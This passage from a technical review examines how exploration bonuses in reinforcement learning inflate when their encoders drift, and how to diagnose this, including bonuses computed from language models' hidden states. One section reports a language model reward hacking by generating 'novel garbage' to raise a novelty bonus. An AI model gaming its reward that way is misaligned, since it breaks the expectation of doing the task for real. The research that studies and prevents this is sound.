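where ε is a small constant and κ is the weight of the penalty. If a step covers a distance of 2, the expression in the minimum is 1 − 4 = −3, so φ's objective falls by 3κ. The code also raises κ when such violations dominate a batch, and lowers it when the steps stay within the limit. Because of the minimum, a short step contributes no more than ε, so many short steps can't easily make up for one that is far too long.

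The encoder is still trained to raise the reward, so some inflation is part of the design. Early in a run, the reward can rise just because φ expands until it reaches the limit. After that, a step can earn at most the length of z. The constraint applies only to transitions in the agent's memory, so the encoder may violate it in places the agent has not visited.

*METRA* avoids shuttling because its reward uses signed differences, which cancel when the agent returns to where it started. The limit on each step doesn't prevent shuttling.

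Measuring distance in steps can understate important changes that happen quickly. Picking up a key takes one step, so it can move the embedding by at most 1, even if the key opens half the environment. The constraint also sets only an upper limit, and *METRA* deliberately uses a small embedding that keeps the directions in which states are most spread out, so other differences may disappear. This compromise worked well for movement. *METRA* was the first unsupervised method to discover, from images alone, varied ways for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots to move around.

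### Distances based on reward

Bisimulation metrics tie distance to the task. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are also close. For a fixed policy in an environment without randomness, the distance is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ·d(x′, y′)

where x′ and y′ are the states that follow x and y, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later differences. Suppose an agent on the line always moves right, stays at position 2 once it gets there, and earns 1 for each step that starts at position 2. With γ = 0.5, positions 1 and 2 are 1 apart, positions 0 and 1 are 0.5 apart, and positions 0 and 2 are 1.5 apart. Doubling the embeddings would break the equation, so the rewards determine the scale.

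Learned distances of this kind can still grow out of control, as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) show in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*. The encoder learns from the predictions of a forward model, which may place the next states too far apart. If the model exaggerates their distance by 20% and γ is 0.9, the target for the current distance is at least 1.08 times the current distance. Each round of training can then enlarge the embeddings by another 8%. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw training diverge this way in a version of the pole-balancing task Cartpole that rewarded the agent only when the pole was almost upright. They stopped the growth by shrinking any embedding longer than a fixed limit, which they derived from the range of possible rewards, and the agent then reached the maximum score.

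Sparse rewards cause the opposite problem. If the agent has never received a reward, giving every state the same embedding satisfies the equation, so the metric provides little information when the agent most needs an exploration bonus.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong counter this by adding the forward model's prediction error to the reward, which makes rewards differ between states. They also train the encoder with an inverse dynamics loss. But the prediction error can create a feedback loop because it is measured in the embeddings. Larger embeddings can produce larger errors, which increase the differences in reward and so require still larger embeddings. Limiting both the prediction bonus and the length of the embeddings can stop this loop.

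Their results on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, are consistent with this. They added irrelevant random numbers to the observations and ran ten seeds. Agents without the prediction bonus earned almost nothing. Agents with the bonus alone trained unstably and failed, while those with both the bonus and the limit on embedding length succeeded. They compared task rewards, not the size of the bonus, so the experiment doesn't establish that inflation caused the instability. In some runs, all the embeddings ended up close to the maximum length, which suggests that the limit set their scale more than the rewards did.

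The more recent *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) computes the exploration bonus from the metric itself, but warns that the raw distance is an unreliable sign of novelty and may encourage the agent to make only local moves. It therefore uses potential-based shaping. In its standard form, this gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step to a next state s′, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to a quantity that depends only on the first and last potentials, so moving in circles brings no lasting gain while Φ stays fixed. If training increases Φ, however, reaching a state with a high potential still gives a larger bonus than before.

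### Well-spread embeddings that ignore the controlled object

Some encoders are trained with a loss that keeps the overall spread of their embeddings fixed. This prevents the embeddings from collapsing or growing without limit, but it doesn't determine which differences between states the distances between them reflect.

Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. They trained LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the embeddings of future observations instead of their pixels. A second loss pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. The environment contained a white ball that bounced around by itself and a red ball that moved only in response to actions. The task was to steer the red ball to a target without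 hitting the white one.

They then took pairs of observations and compared the distance between the embeddings with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.4006 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The embeddings were well spread out, but the distances between them contained essentially no information about the position of the red ball, the only object the agent could control.

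This experiment had no exploration bonus, but under RIDE's formula, an agent using this encoder would earn much of its bonus while the white ball moved, whatever it did with the red ball. Dividing by a running average would not help, because the scale was already fixed. An inverse dynamics loss would probably help, since the action affects only the red ball.

Zhu and colleagues instead trained a small additional network to recover the balls' positions and sizes from the embeddings, and used its loss to train the encoder too. In their main comparison, this raised the correlation for the red ball from −0.010 to 0.431 but lowered it for the white ball from 0.423 to 0.325. The success rate when planning four steps ahead rose from 1.1% to 92.4%.

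An encoder can retain information even when the correlation is low. On a task with a robot arm, LeWorldModel's correlation was 0.010, yet planning succeeded 84.8% of the time. A planner may be able to use information that has little effect on overall distances, but a distance bonus cannot. The remedy also requires the positions of the important objects during training. A simulator can supply them, but in an unfamiliar environment the designer may not know which objects matter.

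## Checking a training run for an inflated bonus

A separate encoder and a limit on the bonus make inflation less likely, but embeddings can still drift, so a designer also has to check the training run. Three measurements take little enough compute to log throughout training. If they look suspicious, the designer can score old trajectories with the new encoder to find out how much of the rise in the bonus the encoder caused.

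### What to log

The first check is to plot the average bonus per step alongside coverage. If the bonus keeps climbing while the agent reaches nothing new, inflation is a likely cause. This pattern follows from the mechanism, but the published curves for RIDE don't confirm it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel plotted the bonus in mazes with twelve rooms but mapped the agents' visits in mazes with ten, so the bonus and coverage can't be compared on the same task. Metoyer's agents earned slightly more intrinsic reward while solving far fewer tasks, but their reward had no encoder.

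Coverage has to be measured over the same period as the bonus, which for many bonuses is a single episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) describes a level with several corridors and episodes just long enough to walk down one. An agent that takes the same corridor every time earns as much episodic bonus as an agent that keeps trying new ones, although its lifetime coverage stops growing after the first episode. In a similar MiniHack level that never changed, agents with an episodic bonus averaged a reward of 0.10 over five seeds, compared with 0.96 for agents whose bonus used lifetime counts. Both bonuses counted positions directly, so a high bonus can occur with flat lifetime coverage even without an encoder.

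A designer can next check the lengths of the embeddings and the distances between them. Saade and colleagues report that the typical distance between embeddings can change considerably during training, because both the encoder and the policy change. Even with a fixed encoder, an agent that visits more varied states collects more widely spread embeddings. The designer can therefore save a few hundred observations early in the run and embed the same ones again at every checkpoint, so that any change in their distances comes from the encoder.

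Which of these numbers matters depends on the bonus. If training adds the same vector to every embedding, the embeddings can get longer without changing RIDE's bonus, because the added vector cancels in φ(s′) − φ(s). The elliptical bonus does depend on length. A single dimension can also grow on its own. Henaff and colleagues (2023) found that NovelD combined with the episodic bonus from Never Give Up did considerably worse on MiniHack than the combinations with E3B. They suggest that one large-scale dimension may have dominated the distances. Logging the variance of each dimension would show whether this happens.

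Where the code can count visits, a designer can also check whether the bonus tracks the true counts. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) made this comparison for three bonuses. The paper's own method pairs every visit to a state with a random vector of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the vector from the state. For a state with n visits, the best prediction is the average of its n vectors. The square of each entry in that average has an expected value of 1/n, so the size of the network's output gives an estimate of n.

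After 100,000 steps in a 42 × 42 grid world, Lobel and colleagues plotted each bonus against the true value of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. Their own bonus followed this value closely. RND's bonus was much noisier and fell faster than 1/√N in frequently visited states. PixelCNN, which derives counts from a model of how probable each image is, gave the same bonus to states with one visit and states with 25.

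Bonuses can therefore stop matching visit counts in practice. Inflation didn't cause the mismatch here, because neither RND nor PixelCNN measures distances between a trained encoder's embeddings. A mismatch isn't always harmful. The RND agent did about as well as the agent with accurate counts in this grid world, and fell further behind only when Lobel and colleagues made the environment more random.

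*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B's bonus approximates a count of visits in the current episode in discrete navigation tasks, so that is the count to use for E3B. If every bonus grows by the same factor, only the slope of the points changes. Uneven growth scatters them, so it helps to log both the slope and a rank correlation. The check doesn't suit RIDE's distance, which isn't meant to track counts.

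| Sign | Evidence from runs |
|---|---|
| Bonus rises while coverage stays flat | None with a learned encoder; expected from the mechanism |
| Embeddings or distances grow | Saade and colleagues report changing distances; Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw growing embeddings make training diverge |
| Bonus stops tracking visit counts | Reported for RND and PixelCNN; only expected as a result of inflation |

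### Why a high bonus proves nothing by itself

Some bonuses, including RIDE's, stay high by design, so a healthy run and an inflated one can produce the same curve.

Breaking the bonus down by action gives more detail. The table repeats the RIDE and ICM figures quoted earlier, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded in a seven-room task called MultiRoomN7S4, and adds those for RND. All are averages over 100 episodes with trained agents.

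| Method | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

RND's bonus was nearly uniform, like ICM's, and its standard deviations (0.0017 to 0.0028) were much larger than the differences between its averages. These figures describe one point in training, so they can't show whether the bonus became inflated. Comparing the same table at two checkpoints, computed on the same stored transitions, could reveal inflation.

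Better evidence that RIDE's bonus guides exploration comes from agents trained for 50 million frames without task reward. In a fixed ten-room maze, the RIDE agent reached the tenth room, the count-based and RND agents the ninth, and the ICM agent the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, the RIDE agent still explored all the rooms, but the count-based agent reached only the fourth, the RND agent the third, and the ICM agent the second. The embeddings could have grown during these runs too, but the bonus still led the agent to new places.

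Henaff and colleagues come closer to a diagnosis in an appendix to their 2023 study, where they plot E3B's episodic bonus alongside the inverse dynamics loss and the task reward for four MiniHack tasks. The agent's full bonus was the product of E3B's and NovelD's. E3B's bonus fell at first, then rose, and fell again once the task reward began to increase. They think the first fall came from the encoder settling, because the inverse dynamics loss levelled off at the same time. They attribute the rise to the policy learning to collect the bonus, and the last fall to the agent turning to the task.

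If they are right about the first fall, changes in an encoder can lower a bonus as well as raise it. Their explanation of the rise is plausible, but the curves don't rule out inflation, because an encoder can keep changing after its loss looks flat. In the earlier example with two actions, doubling the embeddings once more raises the margin from 4 to 8 and lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. That drop would be hard to see on a plot that starts near 0.69, but the elliptical bonus for a new direction would quadruple.

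### Scoring old trajectories with the new encoder

The decisive test keeps the behaviour fixed and changes only the encoder. The designer saves some complete trajectories and a copy of the encoder at an early checkpoint. Later, the code computes the bonus for those trajectories again with the current encoder. The average bonuses in this example are invented:

| | Old trajectories | New trajectories |
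|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 0.50 | – |
| New encoder | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The bonus has risen by 0.30. The old trajectories earn 0.24 more than before, although the behaviour in them is unchanged, so 0.24 of the rise is inflation. The remaining 0.06 reflects the change in behaviour, as measured with the new encoder.

That remainder isn't necessarily exploration, so it helps to fill in the missing cell too. In the earlier example with three positions on a line, moving the embeddings from even spacing to 0, 1 and 4 gave the agent a reason to switch from sweeping the whole line to shuttling between positions 1 and 2. The totals for ten steps are:

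| | Sweeping (old behaviour) | Shuttling (new behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 10 | 10 |
| New encoder | 20 | 28 |

The total bonus rises by 18. Scoring the old behaviour, sweeping, with the new encoder raises it by 10, so the switch to shuttling adds the other 8. But under the old encoder, shuttling earns no more than sweeping, and both visit the same three positions. The agent gained the extra 8 only by moving where the new encoder had stretched the distances.

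The test needs raw observations because the new encoder can't take old embeddings as input. The saved encoder should include any running statistics that normalise its inputs. For E3B, the code has to rebuild the matrix C with each encoder, but RIDE's visit counts stay the same. If the training code divides the bonus by a running standard deviation, the designer should compare the values before that division, because dividing could hide growth in the bonus.

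A count-based bonus is a useful control. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that visit counts are the only part of such a bonus that changes during training, so scoring the same trajectories with the same counts at two checkpoints should give identical results. Any difference means the test has a bug.

Prediction-error bonuses such as ICM's need more care because the forward model may have trained on the old trajectories since the first checkpoint. Its error on them should then have fallen, which could mask growth in the embeddings. One solution is to train a fresh forward model for each encoder, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and compare the two models' errors.

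A higher bonus on old trajectories can also have a good cause. An encoder may give two rooms nearly the same embedding at first and later learn to tell them apart, which raises the bonus for walking between them. To check for this, the designer can divide each transition's new distance by its old one. If the ratio is about 1.5 everywhere, lowering ω by a third compensates. If the ratio is 1 for most transitions and 5 for a few, the designer has to check whether those few are, for example, moves through doors to new rooms or flips of a light switch.

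### Checking for policy gradients in the bonus encoder

The scoring test measures inflation without identifying its source. One possible source, a gradient from the policy or value loss, is easy to check directly. In PyTorch, the check on a single batch looks like this:

```
for p in all_parameters:
    p.grad = None
(policy_loss + value_loss).backward()
for name, p in bonus_encoder.named_parameters():
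    assert p.grad is None or p.grad.abs().max() == 0, name
```

The check should include the value loss because, in a shared trunk, this loss can inflate the bonus even when the code treats every reward as a constant. The designer should then run the same code with the inverse dynamics loss, which ought to produce nonzero gradients. If it doesn't, the code is probably checking the wrong weights.

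A policy update can change the encoder even when these gradients are zero. If the policy's optimiser also holds the encoder's weights, momentum or weight decay may move them. An encoder with batch normalisation can update its running statistics whenever it processes a batch in training mode. A stricter check is to embed a fixed set of observations, perform one policy update without training the encoder, and embed the observations again. The two sets of embeddings should match exactly.

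Passing these checks rules out only this route, because the encoder's own losses can still enlarge the embeddings.

### Measures that don't use the encoder

In a grid world, coverage is the fraction of reachable positions that the agent has visited. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tracked coverage, the number of distinct observations, the task reward, the randomness of the policy, and when the agent first, second and third reached the goal. They tested four kinds of intrinsic reward in four MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. Drift in a bonus encoder can affect these measures only by changing what the agent does.

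When the agents received a symbolic description of the grid, a count-based bonus led to fast coverage and the best task reward. But DIAYN, which trains an agent to perform distinguishable behaviours, generally earned the least task reward, even though it had the highest coverage in most tasks after fine-tuning on the task reward.

The time to the first success can also mislead. In the larger DoorKey task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. An agent rewarded for keeping its actions random reached the goal for the first time after about 590,000 frames on average, compared with 1.09 million for an agent using ICM. But the ICM agent reached its third success sooner, after 1.7 million frames compared with 3.3 million. Kayal and colleagues suggest that random actions help an agent find a reward but not learn to return to it. The averages are rough, because the standard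 deviations for the agent rewarded for random actions were about as large as the means.

Measuring coverage by counting distinct observations can miss movement, because many positions in an empty room look alike. Counting positions misses other changes, such as picking up a key. In Henaff and colleagues' KeyRoom task, where the agent needs a key to reach the exit, neither lifetime nor episodic bonuses worked when they counted positions. When they counted the game's messages instead, the average rewards were 0.97 and 0.89, respectively. A coverage measure should therefore include the changes that matter for the task.

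In Habitat, a simulator of 3D indoor spaces, the same study defined coverage as the share of the total area that the agent's line of sight revealed during an episode. Henaff and colleagues measured it over 100 episodes in buildings the agents had not trained in.

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, add a measure of how much a bonus changes the agent's final behaviour. They ran each trained agent for N = 5,000 steps and compared the number of steps it spent on each square, S, with the number for an agent trained without a bonus, S′:

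D = (1/N)·Σ |S(i, j) − S′(i, j)|

They averaged this over ten maps. The result is 0 if the two agents divide their time among the squares identically and 2 if they never visit the same square. An agent that spent half its time on squares the other never visits, and divided the rest in the same proportions as the other agent, would score 1.

In FourRooms, where the agent searches four connected rooms for a goal, the divergence was 0.62 with a count-based bonus, 0.76 with ICM and 0.84 with a reward for random actions. Coverage was about the same with and without a bonus, but all three bonuses lowered the average task reward, the count-based one only slightly. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the intrinsic rewards probably distracted the agents. Inflation can't explain the drop with the count-based bonus, which has no encoder. For ICM, scoring old trajectories could show whether the encoder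 played a part.

A large divergence can be harmless. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open two doors in the right order, the agent with ICM had a divergence of 0.77 but learned the task in all ten runs, while the agent without a bonus failed in two. Two runs without a bonus will also diverge from each other, so a designer needs to measure that divergence as a baseline.

### Telling inflation from other failures

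Other failures can produce similar curves. The table shows what their mechanisms would lead one to expect.

| Failure | Bonus | Old trajectories with the new encoder | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Rises | Earn more | Need not change |
| Noisy television | Stays high near the noise | Earn about the same, unless the encoder starts to represent the noise | Stalls |
| Vanishing bonus | Falls close to zero | Earn the same or less | Stalls before it is complete |
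| Varied but uninformative experience | Stays high | Need not change | Can be high |

If a noisy television is raising the bonus, removing the noise should lower it, whereas an inflated bonus would stay high. Old trajectories that contain the noise may also earn more if the encoder has started to represent it, so the designer should score some old trajectories without the noise. A noisy television can also slow learning in an agent that has no encoder. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel added the ball that changes colour, their count-based agent took longer to learn, probably because each new colour created more states with low counts.

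They also report that once the bonuses of the count-based, RND and ICM agents had become very small, the agents had difficulty identifying which actions led to anything new and got trapped in parts of the maze. Normalising the bonus can hide how small it has become.

Varied but uninformative experience is harder to detect. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett construct an environment with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses to inspect or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to its buttons with random symbols whose probabilities it already knows, but playing never reveals whether the alarm will ring. Either way, the agent can observe the alarm if it rings.

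The inspecting agent learns strictly more than a playing agent. It could make up a convincing record of a playing agent's experience by copying its own observations of the alarm and drawing the display's symbols from the known probabilities. A playing agent can't make up an inspecting agent's record, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

A count-based bonus nevertheless favours playing. Each observation has one of four labels, and a label that has appeared N times before earns 1/√(N + 1). Over 400 steps, the inspecting agent observes label 0 almost every time and earns about 40. A playing agent can press the button that produces labels 2 and 3, which spreads its observations over three labels and earns about 64. The paper proves that over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. Rewards for surprising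 observations and for influence over future observations also favour playing.

How much the agent loses by playing depends on which alarms are likely. For rewards that depend on beliefs, the paper assumes the alarm has an even chance of never ringing, and each delay is half as likely as the delay one step shorter. Ten silent checks then reduce the chance of a later ring from one half to about 0.1%, so an agent that plays can usually guess correctly. The paper's criterion is stricter because it requires an agent's record to be good enough for every possible delay.

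Scoring old trajectories would not help in this environment because the counts involve no encoder, and counting distinct observations would favour the playing agent. In a simulator, a designer can instead test how much information the agent's observations contain about the environment. For example, the designer could hide a different fact in each episode, such as which of two keys opens a door, and train a classifier to infer it from the observations. If the classifier does no better than chance while the bonus and coverage are high, the agent's varied experience probably contains little information about that fact.

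## Bonuses computed from a language model's own hidden states

In reinforcement learning for language models, the policy is the model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is a complete answer. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks the result. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the reward is as sparse as in a large maze.

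A language model also provides a ready-made encoder. At each token, every layer computes a vector called a hidden state. Averaging these vectors over an answer gives an embedding, and a designer can reward answers whose embeddings differ from the rest. But the same network then produces both the answers and the embeddings used to score their novelty, so each policy update changes both. The policy and the bonus again share a trunk, and here only a single matrix separates the trunk's last hidden state from the token probabilities.

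The earlier derivation for a policy with two actions also applies here. To make a token more likely, training moves the hidden state before it towards that token's row in the output matrix and away from the rows of competing tokens. If the bonus favours two answers because they differ, training moves each answer's hidden states towards the rows for its own tokens. The answers' embeddings can then move further apart even if neither answer's wording changes.

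E3B did worse in MiniHack when it used the policy's own features, possibly because the policy started untrained and its features carried too little information. A language model has already learned rich features before reinforcement learning begins, so missing information is less of a concern, but its features could still drift during training.

### RepExp

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) apply the elliptical bonus to hidden states in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* and call the method RepExp. They first tested it without training the model. The model wrote thousands of answers to each problem, and RepExp chose which to send to the verifier. It picked one at random, then repeatedly added the answer with the highest bonus relative to those already picked. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by about 50% or more over random picks on four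 of five tasks.

The embeddings could not inflate because the weights were fixed. The result is therefore good evidence that a language model's hidden states contain useful information about how answers differ. However, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse. RepExp also did not help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes token choice more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers have unusual embeddings but are no more likely to be correct.

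For training, they add the bonus to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward for answer i is:

r_i = correct_i + β·h_iᵀ C⁻¹ h_i, with C = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ + λI

Here correct_i is 1 or 0, and h_i is the average of the answer's last-layer hidden states, minus the average for the group. The code reduces h_i to 32 dimensions with a random projection (128 for the hardest benchmark) and draws a new projection at every training step. It builds C from the eight answers in the current group, so earlier answers to the same problem don't affect it.

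The hidden states in this formula have the same parameter symbol, θ, as the policy being trained, so the embeddings come from the current policy, not a frozen copy. However, the theoretical work that inspired the method proves its benefits for frozen features.

C includes the answer being scored, which keeps the elliptical term below 1. With β = 0.01, novelty can add at most 0.01 to an answer's reward, compared with 1 for being correct. That sounds negligible, but standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers are correct, the correctness rewards cancel and each answer's training signal becomes

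(b_i − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

where b is the elliptical term. β has dropped out, so on problems the model already solves, the bonus determines the whole update however small its weight.

The same would happen if all eight answers were wrong, and training would reinforce the most unusual wrong answers at full strength. RepExp withholds the bonus from such groups because Tuyls and colleagues found that it hurt performance, but wrong answers still receive it in groups with both right and wrong answers.

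The experiments trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds per task and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@k for small k but lowered it below the starting model's level for large k. The model became more reliable on some problems but lost its occasional successes on others. RepExp preserved or improved pass@k at large k, with little loss at small k. On AIME 2024, it needed 80 samples to match the pass rate that ordinary GRPO reached with 256.

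RepExp was also compared with Unlikeliness, which gives correct answers more reward if the current policy assigns them low probability. At pass@256, RepExp was 2.1 to 4.1 times as sample-efficient as Unlikeliness across the three tasks. On AIME, though, Unlikeliness was slightly ahead until k reached 64.

Pass@k depends only on the verifier, so an inflated bonus cannot make these results look better than they are. But good pass rates don't show that the embeddings did not change during training. Tuyls and colleagues also evaluated the checkpoint that had the best pass@1 on validation problems, so a problem with the bonus after that checkpoint would not have affected the scores.

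### What drift would do to a bounded bonus

RepExp's bonus stays bounded even if the embeddings grow, but that growth could stop the bonus from distinguishing a new approach from a rewording of an old one.

Suppose a group contains seven nearly identical answers and an eighth that takes a different approach. The eighth lies one unit from the others, every embedding also has a component of length 0.1 in a direction of its own, and λ is 1. The table shows the bonus, before multiplication by β, as all the embeddings grow.

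| Scale of the embeddings | Different answer | Each near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.411 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.865 | 0.446 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.867 |

At a large scale, both bonuses approach 7/8, because subtracting the group's average leaves the eight embeddings with seven independent directions and each answer gets an equal share. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the bonus would then have almost no effect. If all eight are right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge the small differences between their bonuses.

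It is unclear how far real embeddings would grow. Qwen models rescale each final hidden state before applying the output matrix, which limits its length. But RepExp uses differences from the group's average, which can still grow as the angles between hidden states widen.

The re-scoring test is easy to run here, because the designer only needs to save some groups of answers as text and embed them with an early and a late checkpoint, using the same random projection for both. The designer should also compare the distances between the embeddings, since the bounded bonus could hide most of their growth.

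### The same bonus without a verifier

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tests a variant of RepExp on short-story writing, which has no correct answer. Qwen3-4B writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. A story's main reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, averaged over a list of criteria that grows during training.

The novelty bonus again uses the current policy's hidden states, even though the judge is frozen. The code scales each embedding to length 1, computes the elliptical bonus, standardises it within the group and multiplies it by 0.1. A story one standard deviation more novel than its group's average therefore gets an extra 0.1, less than the 0.14 it would get for winning one more comparison on every criterion.

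The paper also tries adding a usefulness reward, which favours stories that make the other seven easier for the model to predict when it sees them as an example. The results on three writing benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Novelty and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, wins against the base model | 73.9% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Creative Writing v3, wins against the base model | 69.3% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
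| LechMazur, score out of 100 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

The paper reports that these additions sometimes bring strong gains. The table gives only weak support for this in the case of the novelty bonus alone, because two win rates fell sharply and the third score rose by 1.3 points. FictionBench win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% across three other orderings of the criteria, so the drop to 60.0% is larger than the variation between those runs.

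Longer embeddings cannot explain the drop, because the code fixes their length. Changes in their angles could have contributed, but unusual stories may also just be worse. Standardising can also keep the bonus high when it should fall, as with the agent that stays in one room. If all eight stories are nearly the same, trivial novelty can receive as large a bonus as real novelty.

Taking the embeddings from the frozen judge instead of the policy could separate these explanations. The judge is a copy of the starting model and already runs throughout training, so this would not require another copy of the model. If the win rates still fell, drift in the policy's hidden states would not be the reason.

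### Giving the bonus to a separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), propose not applying the bonus to the model they intend to use. In their method, Exploration-Distillation, an explorer trains with a novelty bonus and a separate student learns from the explorer's best answers.

The explorer's bonus comes from random network distillation applied to its own hidden states at three intermediate layers. The target networks are frozen, but their inputs are the current policy's hidden states, which change as the policy is updated. After an update, an answer the policy has given before can produce hidden states on which the predictors have never trained, so the answer looks new again. If the hidden states double in size, the outputs of the target and predictor networks roughly double, and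 so does the error until the predictors adapt. The code does not normalise the bonus.

When Punjwani and Goldblum paid this bonus for every answer, training became unstable. The model could raise its reward "simply by generating novel garbage". They therefore pay it only for correct answers:

r = r_correct + λ·novelty·[1 if correct, otherwise 0] + r_length

where r_correct is 1 or −1 and r_length is a penalty for very long answers. The garbage was reward hacking, but it was a change in what the model wrote. Punjwani and Goldblum report no lengths of hidden states or distances between them, so their results don't show whether inflation also occurred.

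The correctness condition guarantees that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, apart from the length penalty, but training can still make some correct answers less likely. Suppose a group has one wrong answer with a reward of −1 and three correct ones whose bonuses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4 bring their rewards to 1.1, 1.1 and 5. The average reward is 1.55, so training makes the two correct answers with rewards of 1.1 less likely. An unnormalised bonus that grows with the hidden states makes such cases more common.

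Even with the correctness condition, adding the bonus directly to training slightly hurt performance. Mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was lower than with the baseline, a GRPO variant called DAPO. It fell from 45.63% to 45.08% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 62.58% to 62.20% for Qwen3-4B and from 29.63% to 29.21% for Ministral-3-3B. Scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following fell below the original model's. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward covers only mathematics, so it cannot detect or repair damage elsewhere. They call the drops modest but expect larger ones in longer runs.

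In Exploration-Distillation, the explorer trains for 200 steps. A filter then keeps the shortest correct answer to each problem, up to 500 in all, and discards answers with repetition loops. The student starts as a copy of the original model, learns to imitate these answers, and trains for another 100 steps with no novelty bonus. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Mean accuracy |
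|---|---|
| DAPO for 300 steps | 45.63% |
| DAPO for 300 steps, with the RND bonus added directly | 45.08% |
| DAPO for 1,200 steps | 47.28% |
| Student of an explorer with the RND bonus | 48.93% |
| Student of an explorer with a nearest-neighbour bonus | 47.37% |
| Student of an explorer with an elliptical bonus | 48.06% |

The nearest-neighbour and elliptical versions scale the final hidden states to length 1. The RND version leaves its inputs unscaled, yet it produced the best student. This result doesn't show that the RND bonus was stable, because the students in the table never received a bonus and were measured after a filter had removed the explorer's bad answers. On AIME 2024, imitating unfiltered answers and then training scored 49.79%, imitating filtered answers without further training scored 49.84%, and DAPO scored 50.05%. Only the full procedure did clearly better, at 52.76%.

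The nearest-neighbour version compares each answer with up to 4,096 earlier correct ones, and the elliptical version keeps a running matrix of past embeddings. Unless the code recomputes these records after every update, embedding drift alone could make a repeated answer look new.

A count of different final answers, which doesn't use hidden states, suggests that the bonus changed the explorer's behaviour and not just its embeddings. On AIME 2024, the model trained with DAPO gave an average of 8.5 different final answers per problem, while the explorer gave 11.6 with λ = 0.25 and 23.6 with λ = 2. But each problem has only one correct final answer, so nearly all of the additional answers were wrong. The student of the λ = 2 explorer gave 7.9 different answers per problem, fewer than the DAPO model.

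The explorer's bonus can still inflate when the student is separate from the explorer, but the damage is limited to wasted training and poorer examples, many of which the filter can remove.

### Paying only for correct answers

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also requires a correct answer, but it embeds each answer with a separate model, the small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's highest cosine similarity to other answers in the group or to recent correct answers to the same problem. The encoder does not train with the policy, so the similarity between any two texts does not change.

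They add the bonus after GRPO has normalised the correctness rewards. This avoids the problem in the example with four answers, because a nonnegative bonus cannot lower a correct answer's training signal. It also keeps the bonus from dominating the update when all the answers are correct, because GRPO doesn't divide the bonus by its own small standard deviation.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the novelty reward raised average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed attempts from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

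Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the bonus in the full method:

| Weight of the bonus | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

With the bonus weighted at 5, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, even though the encoder was fixed and only correct answers earned the bonus. ExTra's bonus cannot inflate, but one that had inflated fivefold would act like this larger weight, so the experiment gives an idea of how much inflation could hurt performance.

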